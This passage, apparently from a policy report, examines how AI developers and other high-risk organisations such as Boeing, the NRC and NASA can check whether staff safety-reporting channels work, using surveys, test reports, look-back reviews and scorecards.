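The guardian's independence is also limited because the trust employs and pays them. The National Guardian's Office provided some outside support, but in July 2025 Penny Dash's review of patient safety bodies recommended abolishing it, and the government agreed. Trusts were to keep their guardians. Abolishing the office may reduce duplicated work, but guardians lose a body they can turn to when their own board is the problem.

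### Boeing's reports before and after the door plug

Boeing expanded its confidential reporting after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Employees can use its Speak Up system to report safety or quality problems, including anonymously, and the company assigns someone to investigate. Congress later ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to convene a panel of outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture.

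The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents, carried out more than 250 interviews and published 27 findings in February 2024. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees over safety culture. Staff were unsure which of several reporting systems to use and when, and some doubted that reports would stay confidential. Managers in an employee's own chain of command could investigate her report, which threatened the investigation's impartiality and her anonymity. The panel also found that Boeing didn't reliably tell people what had happened to their reports.

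These failures are in routing and follow-up rather than publicity, and Boeing could have found most of them by tracking a few reports from start to finish.

In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing because factory workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without recording the work, so nobody inspected it. The accident is therefore weak evidence that people stayed silent, since those who could have stopped the aircraft from leaving the factory may not have known that anything was wrong.

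That spring, Boeing said that employees had filed over 500% more Speak Up reports since January than in the same period of 2023. It presented this as a sign that staff were less afraid of retaliation. A rise of 500% means six times as many reports, which is too large to dismiss as chance. But several explanations fit:

- Staff trusted the system more.
- They trusted it no more than before, but executives were urging everyone to use it and the accident had made every loose part look alarming.
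- They had lost confidence in their own managers and reported through Speak Up what they would once have told a supervisor.
- Factory checks after the accident uncovered more problems.

The second and fourth explanations would raise the number of reports without staff becoming any less afraid, and the third could even mean that the workplace had become worse. To tell the explanations apart, Boeing would need to know how many reports were serious, how many came from departments that had previously been quiet, and how many led to a repair. It would also need to ask whether staff had told a manager first. Boeing can't learn any of this from the total, and an AI developer couldn't learn it from a sudden rise in hotline reports after a scandal.

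Boeing later said it had changed Speak Up to improve confidentiality and keep people informed about their reports. Schedule pressure continued during the same period, however. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who approves aircraft on the FAA's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX that the colleague had judged didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing is the closest of the four organisations to an AI developer, and this incident closely resembles what the tester might face in launch week.

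### Training people to speak up

The cheapest programme is a training course, and healthcare employers have tried many. *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Aled Jones and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies from several countries. Most of the programmes trained the people expected to speak up, for example in how to phrase a concern to a senior colleague. Few studies measured whether participants then spoke up more at work or whether patients came to less harm. Many relied on participants' ratings of their own confidence after the course.

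Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up by randomly assigning 71 practising anaesthetists to take part in a simulated operation either before or after the workshop. During the operation, actors playing a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that deserved a challenge. The anaesthetists who had already taken the workshop were not significantly more likely to speak up, and they did not speak up significantly better.

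The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a longer course might work better. But it measured what people did, which is rare in this research. The same workshop might have looked successful on a questionnaire.

In a more recent trial covering more than 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company, Silvia Castro, Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe (2022) randomly chose some managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their staff. Psychological safety rose when the meetings focused on each employee's individual needs. This is stronger evidence than a survey alone, because the random choice makes other explanations unlikely. However, the trial measured how employees felt, not whether anyone raised a concern or a manager acted on one.

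Training staff to raise concerns does not fix the later steps. In the invented example of 100 dangers, two thirds of the concerns that staff raised were lost at those steps. An AI developer could train the tester well to phrase her objection and still launch on Thursday without reading it. Training the launch manager to respond would address a later step, but researchers have tested this kind of training much less.

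### What carries over to AI developers

The NRC and NASA handle disagreements about risk formally without treating them as misconduct. Their procedures have deadlines, written reasons and an appeal, and neither requires the objector to prove that someone broke a rule. OpenAI sets firm deadlines for misconduct but none for safety concerns. The NRC's DPO directive does nearly the reverse, setting detailed targets for disagreements and sending misconduct to the inspector general. A developer could argue that its disagreements are harder to resolve, but it can't reasonably argue that the need for judgement makes a timetable impossible.

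The procedures can't protect staff on their own. NRC employees are hard to dismiss, have a union and can complain to an independent inspector general. Even so, 18% worried in 2014 that filing a DPO could harm their careers, and another 46% were unsure. Most staff at American AI developers have none of these protections, and many have more money at stake, so they would probably be more afraid to use the same procedure. Their one advantage is that a sought-after AI researcher can find another job more easily than a nuclear inspector can, unless other developers also regard her as a troublemaker.

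Most of what is known about the NRC programme's failures would probably never have come out if a private company had run it. Lochbaum got the NRC's study through a freedom of information request, and members of Congress could ask for every dissent. An AI developer can keep an equivalent study to itself, even under California's SB 53, because the summaries that law requires go to officers and directors, not to the public.

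Confidentiality also affects the quality of a review. An NRC panel can consult a national laboratory when nobody in the agency knows enough. An AI developer would find it harder to consult outside experts, because they need permission to see unreleased models. Even inviting an outsider can lead to a dispute if the rules are unclear, as happened over how OpenAI's staff communicated with METR.

Nuclear panels also have more to measure a decision against. At Palo Verde, the licence allowed 10 days with one generator, so the dispute was about whether the reasons for an exception were good enough. There is no agreed minimum number of red-teaming days, so the tester's panel would have to decide how much testing was enough as well as whether the company had done it, and different panels could easily reach different answers. Written reasons would therefore be more useful at AI developers, because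 later panels could compare cases and gradually build a standard.

Competition gives AI developers more to lose from delay. The NRC has no rival that could license a reactor first, and postponing a shuttle flight cost NASA money but didn't drive away customers. A developer that holds back a model for a month may lose users to a competitor, and its managers can argue that the delay won't make the world safer if someone else launches a similar model. Boeing faced similar pressure, and the panel of experts found its reporting system inadequate even though a regulator could ground its aircraft.

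The NRC's new targets are still too slow for the tester, who has until Thursday. NASA's system suits her better because named people must approve or refuse a launch at a definite moment. A review after a model's release can still help if the company runs the model on its own servers, since it can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back.

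Finally, formal dissents will probably be few. The NRC receives about ten or fewer a year across both of its procedures, out of thousands of decisions. If a developer received a similar number, one angry manager or generous settlement could change its annual success rate by ten percentage points. Its surveys would also be small, with the same conflict between publishing results and protecting respondents, so most of the useful evidence would have to come from reading individual cases closely.

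## How to check whether a channel works

Hotline figures cover only the concerns that somebody raised. To learn about the rest, a company has to question its staff or study its own incidents. To learn what became of the concerns it received, somebody has to read the files. Each step of the chain needs its own check:

| Step | How to check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice a danger and think it worth raising | Look back after incidents | Dangers that haven't yet caused an incident |
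| Somebody raises it | Anonymous survey about concerns held back | What the concerns were and whether they were justified |
| It reaches someone who can decide, in time | Tracer test | Concerns that a manager talked someone out of |
| That person weighs it on its merits | Independent review of case files | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| The company carries out the decision | Compare the decision with test and launch records | Whether the decision was right |
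| The person who spoke up suffers no harm | Compare careers a year later | Harm too small to affect pay, ratings or departures |

A *tracer test* means sending a known or fictional report through a channel and following it to the end.

### What the number of reports can show

The number of reports a hotline receives isn't enough to work out how many dangers staff noticed or what share of them they reported. If the hotline at the tester's company received ten safety concerns last year, staff might have noticed 20 dangers and reported half of them, or noticed 100 and reported a tenth.

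Many executives seem to assume that fewer reports are better. The accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch write in NAVEX's *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that compliance officers often told them about leadership teams that aimed for zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the hotline.

Stubben and Welch's 2020 study suggests that a busy hotline is usually a good sign. They used anonymised records from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies, of reports about harassment, theft, accounting, workplace safety and similar matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives results from an early version of the study, covering more than 900 public companies. The table compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation. If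 use follows a bell curve, about five in six companies use their hotlines less than a company one standard deviation above the average.

| Period afterwards | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

A company that would otherwise have had 30 lawsuits over three years would have about 28. Heavy use of the hotline was not associated with more reports to regulators. According to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019), a later version of the study covered nearly two million reports from about 1,000 companies and also found fewer government fines.

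Stubben and Welch found that companies with busy hotlines had fewer lawsuits, and argue that they would have had more if a high number of reports mainly reflected serious problems. That is a good argument against treating reports as bad news, but it doesn't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies with busy hotlines were also older and more profitable, and companies with weak corporate governance used their hotlines less. Good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits by other means.

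In NAVEX Global's *Hotlines & Headlines* (2019), companies in the lowest fifth for hotline use paid average fines of $10.7 million, compared with less than $5 million for those in the second-highest fifth. NAVEX, which sells hotlines, concludes that active hotlines can lower fines by up to $8 million, but its comparison can't separate the hotline's effect from other differences between the companies. A company could get better evidence by promoting its hotline first in a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing the two halves.

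Harassment lawsuits are also common enough to count, while the worst harms from AI are rare. An AI developer could therefore use the study to reject a target of zero reports, but not to claim that its busy hotline makes its models safer.

Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, illustrate the same ambiguity with the 2017 jump in sexual harassment claims. People may have become more willing to report harassment that had gone on for years as the #MeToo movement grew.

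Report counts are more useful when the company breaks them down. Ten reports about one manager suggest a different problem from ten reports from ten departments. A year without reports would be unremarkable in the catering team but worrying in the red team, whose job is to find problems.

### Four questions for staff

Staff keep quiet for different reasons, so a survey should cover awareness, fear, expected effect and silence separately. For example:

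- If your manager rejected a safety concern, where else in the company could you take it?
- If you took it there, would you expect to suffer for it?
- Would you expect it to make any difference?
- In the past 12 months, have you had a safety concern that you didn't raise with anyone who could act on it?

Suppose 90% of the red team can name another route for raising safety concerns and 10% expect to suffer for using it, but only 15% think using it would make any difference. Neither more publicity for the hotline nor a stronger rule against retaliation will help this team, and Edmondson's team-safety scale would not detect the problem.

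The first question is open because people tend to claim that they know a policy, and asking them to name the route tests whether they do. The last question should ask about a definite period and an actual event, since people are bad at predicting whether they would speak up. It should also leave out any reason for silence, unlike the question in the Movchan survey.

Missing answers can distort a survey's results more than the wording of its questions. Suppose 400 of 600 employees respond and 20% of them, or 80 people, say they held back a concern. If none of the other 200 did, the true share is 13%, but if all of them did, it is 47%. Both extremes are unlikely, but a company that publishes the 20% should also publish the response rate.

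The question about silence is also the one staff have most reason to answer falsely. If the tester admits she kept quiet about the shortened test and her answer leaks, both she and her manager will look bad.

### Surveys that hide individual answers

A survey can protect her by recording some "no" answers as "yes" at random. Suppose 400 employees answer the question about silence. The software leaves every "yes" alone but changes each "no" to a "yes" with a probability of 0.2, called the flip rate. Everybody knows the rule, so a manager who sees a "yes" beside the tester's name can't be sure she gave it.

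The company can still work out how many people held something back. If the true share is *t*, the recorded share of "yes" answers is *t* + 0.2 × (1 − *t*), so:

*t* = (recorded share − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

If the software records "yes" for 36% of staff, the true share is (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 20%. Counting people gives the same result. Of the 400 staff, 80 really answered "yes" and 320 answered "no". The software changed about 64 of the "no" answers to "yes", so it recorded about 80 + 64 = 144 "yes" answers, which is 36% of 400.

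Only 80 of the 144 recorded "yes" answers, or 56%, are real. A manager who knew only the overall result would put the chance that the tester had held something back at 20%. Seeing her recorded "yes" would raise that to 56%, so her protection is far from complete. A flip rate of 0.5 would lower the 56% to 33%.

The method makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents and a flip rate of 0.2, an estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The company would need 900 respondents to bring the margin back to 4 points. With a flip rate of 0.5, the margin for 400 people grows to almost 10 points. For a red team of 12, the method is nearly useless at any flip rate high enough to protect anyone.

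*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the margin of error by fixing the number of changed answers in advance, for example at exactly 2 in every 10 respondents. For the 400 employees, this would cut the margin to between 4 and 5 points. But fixing the number weakens the protection if the answers leak. If exactly two answers in a team of ten are set to "yes" and the file contains five, at least three are real.

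In an older method, each respondent rolls a die in private, answers "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. Nobody else can alter or trace the roll, but the respondent can ignore it. Frightened people often answer "no" whatever the die shows, and if enough of them do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. If the software randomly changes answers instead, respondents can't undo the protection, but they have to trust whoever runs it.

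Boudreau and colleagues tested the method by phone with 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They asked whether the workers' direct supervisors had threatened or harassed them, and randomly assigned each worker either to be asked directly or to have their answers protected with a flip rate of 0.2.

| Behaviour by the supervisor | Direct question | Estimate from protected answers |
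|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The estimates in the last column combine several versions of the survey. Protection alone raised reports of threats by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. Friendly conversation before the sensitive questions and not recording the worker's team had at most weak effects.

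The undercount from direct questioning was largest for the two most serious kinds of behaviour. If the same holds at AI developers, an ordinary staff survey would pick up complaints about schedules fairly well but miss many of the most important concerns. This evidence is only suggestive, because testers at AI developers are paid far more than garment workers and can find other jobs more easily.

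The researchers also had no independent record of what the supervisors did, so they couldn't check the additional "yes" answers. They assumed that nobody would falsely claim to have been harassed, which is reasonable because such a claim carries so much stigma. Admitting to an unspoken safety concern carries less stigma. Employees who want AI development to slow down might falsely answer "yes" to make a point, and the protection would cover them too.

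Among teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment, only 8% had two or more, so a company that investigated only after a second complaint would miss most cases. Safety concerns at an AI developer often have several witnesses, but the same rule would still miss a concern whenever the other witnesses count on the tester to report it.

Protected answers can't replace a hotline. The company can't investigate an individual "yes", because it may be false and contains no details. The method measures how common silence is, but the company has to find out by other means what staff are silent about.

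### Sending a test report

Some hotlines fail before anyone reads a report. The Harvard professor Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found that about a fifth had faults such as links to the wrong web page, emails that bounced or disconnected phone lines. In one case, the person who answered didn't know the number was a hotline.

The US Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, which NAVEX has reprinted with comments, includes sample questions about company hotlines. Prosecutors may ask whether a company periodically tests its hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish", whether it sets time limits for its responses, and whether it tests if employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it. The questions are not requirements, and like most company surveys, they don't cover whether employees think a report would have any effect.

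An AI developer's test report should resemble the tester's concern more than a theft, because the two may take different routes. Suppose an employee who is in on the test reports on a Monday that a red team got three days instead of two weeks before a Thursday launch. An auditor then records each event:

| Event | When |
|---|---|
| Compliance acknowledges the report | Monday, 11:00 |
| Compliance passes it to a subject-matter expert | Wednesday, 16:00 |
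| It reaches someone who could postpone the launch | The following Monday |
| The employee learns the outcome | Two weeks later |

The concern arrived four days too late, although nobody lost the report or was rude about it. A company that measured only how fast it acknowledges reports would have counted this as a complete success.

A single successful test is weak evidence that a channel works. If a channel loses a fifth of all concerns, one test report still gets through 80% of the time, and five in a row all get through 33% of the time. The company would need 14 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a channel that loses a quarter of its concerns.

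Fictional reports also have drawbacks. They take up the time of people who handle real ones, and a convincing one could delay a launch for no reason. If staff learn that some warnings are drills, they may doubt real ones. The company can limit the damage by telling one senior person outside the normal route, who reveals the test as soon as the report reaches a decision-maker. But then the test stops before the fourth step and can't show whether the decision-maker would have weighed the concern fairly. Anthropic hasn't published the results of its hotline tests.

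An auditor can also follow a real concern, with the consent of the person who raised it. This method checks every step, including the decision, as long as the people handling the concern don't know that someone is watching. But the auditor can't choose the concern and might wait months for one as urgent as the tester's.

Test reports are hardest to use with managers, to whom most concerns are first raised, because having employees deceive their own managers would probably do more harm than good. It is better to survey staff about what happened to the last concern they raised in person.

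### How inspectors review nuclear plants

The NRC runs a dissent programme for its own staff and also inspects how power plants handle their workers' concerns. Under NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2024), a team of inspectors spends about 250 hours on each plant every two years. They choose a sample of problems from the plant's records. The sample can include cases from the plant's employee concerns programme, which staff can use if they don't want to go through their managers.

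For each problem, the inspectors check whether staff recorded it promptly, the plant gave it the right priority and the repair fixed the original fault. If the plant postponed or cancelled a repair, they look for a written assessment of the risk. They follow some problems back at least five years because faults such as corrosion develop slowly. A similar review at an AI developer would cover the fifth step well. For example, if the safety committee had granted the tester another week, an auditor could check the test logs to see whether her team got it.

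The inspectors also interview staff, including contractors who have worked at the plant for at least six months. They ask whether people are willing to raise concerns, whether they know the alternative routes and whether they have experienced or heard of retaliation. If a department records no problems, the inspectors treat this as a possible sign that its staff's threshold for reporting is too high, which few AI developers would do.

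Under the same procedure, inspectors also compare the problems they find with those the plant had already recorded. An AI developer could give outside testers two weeks with a model and count how many of the weaknesses they find were already in its records. This would help it estimate how many dangers exist when staff have filed ten reports. If the testers find ten weaknesses and staff had already reported five of them, staff are probably reporting about half of all dangers, so ten reports suggest about 20 dangers. If staff had reported only one of the ten, there are probably closer to 100.

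This estimate assumes that outsiders and staff find weaknesses independently. Both groups probably find the obvious ones first, which makes staff look better at finding weaknesses than they are. The estimate also doesn't show whether staff missed the other weaknesses or noticed them and kept quiet.

When inspectors suspect that staff are afraid to raise concerns, the NRC can order a closer look under its *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021). The inspectors read the last 18 months of employee concerns and of complaints made directly to the regulator. They interview the people involved and hold hour-long discussions with 8 to 12 people from the same work group, aiming to reach 10–20% of each group. Supervisors meet separately. The inspectors choose participants at random from the organisation chart, so managers can't send only contented staff.

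NRC inspectors ask about specific events, such as whether anyone knows of a colleague who got a bad response after reporting a concern, or of a concern that the plant recorded but didn't deal with properly. They also ask which groups have worked a lot of overtime, because schedule pressure can make people reluctant to raise problems. The overtime question would also be worth asking a red team in launch week. In its instructions for broader assessments, NRC explains that the unwritten rules about "how we do things around here" may differ from official policy, so inspectors watch how people behave as well as reading documents.

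An auditor should talk to everyone on a red team of 12 rather than a random sample. Group discussions would also need care, since people who fear each other won't admit it in the same room.

Without a technical standard to judge decisions against, an AI developer's auditors could check the fourth step with a blind review. The company removes the decision and everything written after it from 30 old files, and outside experts decide each case afresh. If the experts would have postponed 12 launches and the company postponed 3, the experts may be more cautious. But if the company and the experts disagreed only when a launch date was public, the date probably influenced the company's decisions more than the evidence did. The experts should also decide some cases separately, to show how often they disagree with each other.

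### Following people and looking back at incidents

To find out whether people suffer for speaking up, a company has to look at what happens to them later. In 2018 Utility Dive reported on a leaked page of a survey in which employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said they had missed promotions after using the agency's dissent programmes. A company that checked only when the case closed would miss this, because the next promotion round may be months away.

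A year after each report, the company could compare the pay, performance rating, promotions and projects of the person who made it with those of similar colleagues who raised nothing. The colleagues should have had similar ratings before the report, or the company might mistake an earlier difference for retaliation. This check also detects bias in reviews that managers believe are fair. One poor rating may be fair, but if most people who object get lower ratings the following year, the pattern needs an explanation.

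The number of people who raise concerns will usually be small. Suppose 20 people raised concerns and 5 of them left within a year, while 12% of similar colleagues did. Even if speaking up had no effect on who left, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing 5 or more departures. The company would have a reason to interview those five, but not proof of retaliation. Some may have left because nobody listened to them, which is a different failure. People who reported anonymously can't be included in the comparison unless they agree to identify themselves to an outside auditor.

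Look-back checks start from incidents. After each one, an investigator asks whether anyone on the staff had seen it coming and, if so, what happened to the warning. The results for 12 invented incidents might look like this:

| What the investigator finds | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed the danger | 4 |
| Somebody had noticed but hadn't told anyone who could act | 4 |
| The warning didn't reach a decision-maker in time | 2 |
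| A decision-maker overruled it | 1 |
| The company agreed to act but didn't | 1 |

In eight of the 12 incidents, someone had foreseen the problem. In four of those eight, nobody raised the concern, and a decision-maker overruled a warning in only one, so a better committee would not help this company much. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI did this kind of look-back check on a single incident and attributed the failure to the decision-makers.

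The Union of Concerned Scientists has linked fear of raising concerns to severe safety problems at two American nuclear plants, Millstone and Davis-Besse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns plant owners when it suspects such fear (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017). In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Staff had seen deposits on the lid during earlier shutdowns, and the NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection. The records had contained a warning for years, and the NRC's oversight hadn't been enough to make anyone follow it up.

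Hindsight distorts these checks. After an incident, a vague worry can seem like a clear warning, and people may remember objecting more firmly than they did. So investigators should rely on messages and test notes from before the incident. They should also examine a random sample of launches in the same way. If staff voiced similar worries before half of the launches that went well, a worry before the incident is weak evidence that the company should have listened.

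### Who should do the checking

The board of directors can demand answers but depends on managers for information. The people who write the quarterly summaries required by California's law may have handled the cases themselves, so directors would learn more from a few complete files that they or an auditor chose at random. The Justice Department's questions, as NAVEX reprints them, include whether directors have met privately with compliance staff and whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal. An AI developer's board could ask for a list of the launches that staff concerns had stopped or changed, with the reasons the company gave at the time.

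An outside auditor can compare several companies and pool their records of dissent. Ten dissents a year at one developer are too few to show much, but 50 across five developers might reveal a pattern. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. A developer could reduce it by having the board's safety committee, not the executives, appoint the auditor for a term of several years.

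Regulators are the most independent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can enter a plant, choose which files to review and interview staff without the owner's consent. It also tracks the complaints that plant workers bring directly to it. If these complaints rise while internal reports fall, workers may have stopped trusting the plant's own channel, which the plant couldn't detect from its own figures. No regulator is known to inspect AI developers' channels in this way.

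The EU's Code of Practice gives some indicators of whether a channel works. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys which find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about serious risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. They also include staff actively using internal channels and the company acting appropriately on their reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these indicators, and Meta refused to sign.

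The indicators are a reasonable start, but they have gaps. A company could meet the survey indicator even if every employee thought raising a concern was pointless. The Code doesn't specify how many staff must feel comfortable or what counts as active use, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results.

No AI developer has published results from its internal channel, though Anthropic's informal disclosure to METR comes closest. A company with good results would have an obvious reason to publish them, but its lawyers may advise against it, and so far a company that publishes nothing looks no worse than its competitors.

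### A scorecard

A board or an auditor could fill in this scorecard once a year:

| Measure | Warning sign | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns per 100 staff, by department | None from teams that test dangerous capabilities | Count routine bug reports as safety concerns |
| Staff who can name a route around their manager | Many can't, especially new staff and contractors | Send a reminder the day before the survey |
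| Staff who expect harm, and staff who expect an effect | The safety team is much more pessimistic than other teams | Report only the company-wide average |
| Staff who held back a concern, from a protected survey | The share rises while reports fall | Ask only about "serious violations" |
| Time until a test report reaches someone who can postpone a launch | Longer than the time left before the launch | Warn the hotline team, or stop the clock at the acknowledgement |
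| Old decisions that blind reviewers would have made differently | Most disagreements favour the launch date | Pick friendly reviewers, or leave out difficult files |
| Promised actions that the company completed on time | Other work replaces the extra tests | Promise only easy actions |
| Pay, ratings and departures of people who spoke up, after a year | Worse than those of similar colleagues | Compare them with weak performers, or leave out people who signed a settlement |
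| Incidents that somebody on the staff had seen coming | Somebody warned and nobody acted | Define "incident" narrowly, or interview only managers |

Most of these tricks are harder if someone outside the management chain writes the definitions before the year starts, draws the samples and chooses the test dates. Several can also be detected in another row of the table. A company that relabels bug reports as safety concerns will record more reports, but the share of staff who held something back will stay the same. If managers pressure staff to say they aren't afraid, the departures of people who spoke up may still contradict those answers.

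Combining the rows into one score would lose this information. A company could score 9 out of 10 on eight rows and 0 on the speed of its test reports, and still average 8, even though no staff warnings would arrive before a launch. Tying executives' bonuses to the scorecard would also be risky, because the easiest way to improve several rows is to discourage the people who would lower those scores.

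## Design choices that decide whether a channel works

A company whose scorecard shows warning signs has to change the channel itself. It can change how well the channel protects reporters' identities, who receives their concerns, what anyone must do in response, and whether staff may take concerns outside the company. Hardly anyone has compared two versions of the same channel, so much of the case for each option rests on argument.

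### Anonymity

An anonymous hotline should make a tester less afraid to report a concern, because her manager can't punish someone he can't identify. But if only five people knew that the red team got three days for testing, a report about it must come from one of them. If two were on holiday and one has defended the schedule, the manager has two candidates left.

In the harassment survey by Boudreau and colleagues, not recording workers' teams did little to encourage reports and made results for each team impossible to calculate. Randomly changing some answers increased reports much more, probably because workers could deny their answers even if someone identified them.

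Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate because the investigator can't ask the reporter in person about details such as which tests the team skipped. OpenAI's hotline lets Compliance send questions to an anonymous reporter, which helps if the reporter checks for messages during launch week.

The alternative to anonymity is confidentiality, where a tester gives her name to one person who may not share it without her consent. AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy mentions consent for sharing identifying information only in its EU appendix, so a tester in San Francisco can't tell whether she has the same protection. A developer should probably offer both options, since some people will only report anonymously. It should probably also warn staff that the content of a report may identify them.

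A company can also require every member of the red team to state, before each launch, whether the testing was sufficient and what it left out. Because everyone must answer, no one would stand out by responding or be able to assume that a colleague will raise the problem. However, busy people may write "yes" without thinking. The answers should also go to someone outside the team, because a single "no" would expose its author to the manager.

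### Reacting without exposing the reporter

Even if nobody leaks the tester's name, the company's reaction can reveal that somebody reported a concern. If reviewers only come after a complaint, and they arrive two days before a launch, the launch manager knows that someone complained.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with three people. A leader wants to stop misconduct, a manager may be misbehaving, and an employee knows whether he is. The manager can't see what the employee tells the leader, but he can see whether the leader intervenes, and he can threaten to punish the employee if the leader does.

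If the leader intervenes only after a report, the manager can threaten an employee into silence and never have to carry out the threat, because no intervention follows. But if the leader sometimes intervenes without a report, the manager must then either punish an employee who obeyed him or let the threat lapse. Punishing people also hurts the manager, who may lose a good tester and attract attention, so intimidation becomes less attractive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a leader who responds too sharply to reports will stop receiving them.

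In the model, the leader therefore has to blur the link between reports and interventions. There are two ways to do this, and for dangerous models one is much better. Imagine a company with 100 launches a year, 20 of which prompt a report:

| Which launches the company reviews | Reviews a year | Reviewed launches that had a report | Reports ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a report | 20 | 100% | 0 |
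| Those with a report and a quarter of the others | 40 | 50% | 0 |
| Three quarters of those with a report and a quarter of the others | 35 | 43% | 5 |

Reviewing some launches that nobody has reported halves what a manager can infer from a review about whether someone raised a concern. Ignoring five warnings as well protects staff only slightly more, and one of those five might be the warning that mattered. A developer should therefore protect staff by reviewing more launches, while still responding to every report.

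The protection works only if all reviews look the same. If the reviewers' first question is about the three days, the manager will guess why they came. Reviewers should ask about testing time, skipped tests and changes to the final version at every launch they review.

The model is theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested it on safety concerns. It also assumes that the leader wants to know the truth. If the executives chose Thursday themselves and would rather not hear objections, unprompted reviews won't change their minds.

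### Waiting for a second report

People may also keep quiet because they don't want to go first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a remedy, developed mainly for sexual harassment. A victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who holds it until someone else complains about the same harasser and then files both together. This is called an *escrow*, after the practice of leaving money with a third party until agreed conditions are met.

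An escrow helps because two people are harder to punish or discredit than one, and because a second complaint reassures people who aren't sure that what they saw was wrong. Both reasons apply to the tester, who fears her manager's reaction and doesn't know whether three days are too few.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university with and without an escrow that held each complaint until a second one arrived. They based the simulated behaviour on guesses collected informally from professors and students. In the simulation, the escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, though about three quarters of the complaints in it were never released. When the escrow required three complaints, 97% were never released, and investigations became 2.7% less likely than with no escrow.

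The escrow can backfire because some people who would have complained openly use it instead. Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 5% of those people would switch, and that 15% of those who would otherwise have kept quiet would use the escrow. Applying the same assumptions to witnesses of a safety problem gives these results:

| Witnesses | Chance that each would report alone | Somebody in charge hears, without escrow | With escrow |
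|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.1% | 80.6% |

An escrow therefore helps most when many people know about a problem and nearly all of them are afraid to report it. It makes almost no difference for a red team of three moderately outspoken people.

These figures also don't account for how long a match takes. In the university simulation, complaints might accumulate over five years, but the tester has only until the launch on Thursday. If she deposits her concern on Monday and there is a 20% chance each day that a colleague matches it, the chance of a match within three days is 49%. In the other 51% of cases, the company launches the model while the intermediary still holds her warning.

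Ayres and Unkovic would let people report directly after using the escrow and would design it to encourage this. For safety concerns, the intermediary should contact the tester the day before the launch, tell her that nobody else has filed a matching concern, and ask whether she wants to release hers alone. A concern about an immediate and serious danger shouldn't go into escrow.

Another risk is that colleagues coordinate. The escrow hides whether anyone has already complained, which makes copycat complaints less likely among strangers, but members of a red team can tell each other. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, showed in a theoretical model that heavy punishment for the accused can give potential accusers a reason to coordinate, which can make their reports almost uninformative. One of their remedies is a lighter punishment. An AI developer can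 easily apply it, because two matching concerns about a launch need only trigger a closer look at the tests, not the dismissal of the launch manager.

### Who receives the concern

Each possible recipient has a drawback:

| Recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Knows the work and may be able to act the same day | Often made the decision in question |
| Legal team | Knows which disclosures the law protects | Must act in the company's interest |
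| Compliance team | Is used to handling confidential reports | May not understand the tests |
| Board committee | Can overrule executives | Meets rarely and gets most of its information from managers |
| Outside expert | Doesn't depend on the company for a career | Lacks access and can't postpone a launch |

The legal team is a poor choice to receive the tester's report. Its lawyers represent the company and might help defend it if she later sued over retaliation. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out using *attorney-client privilege*, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, to withhold discussions of a report, so she might not be able to get records that could help her case. OpenAI has reduced the problem by putting Compliance at the centre of its process, though AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of the legal team and executives.

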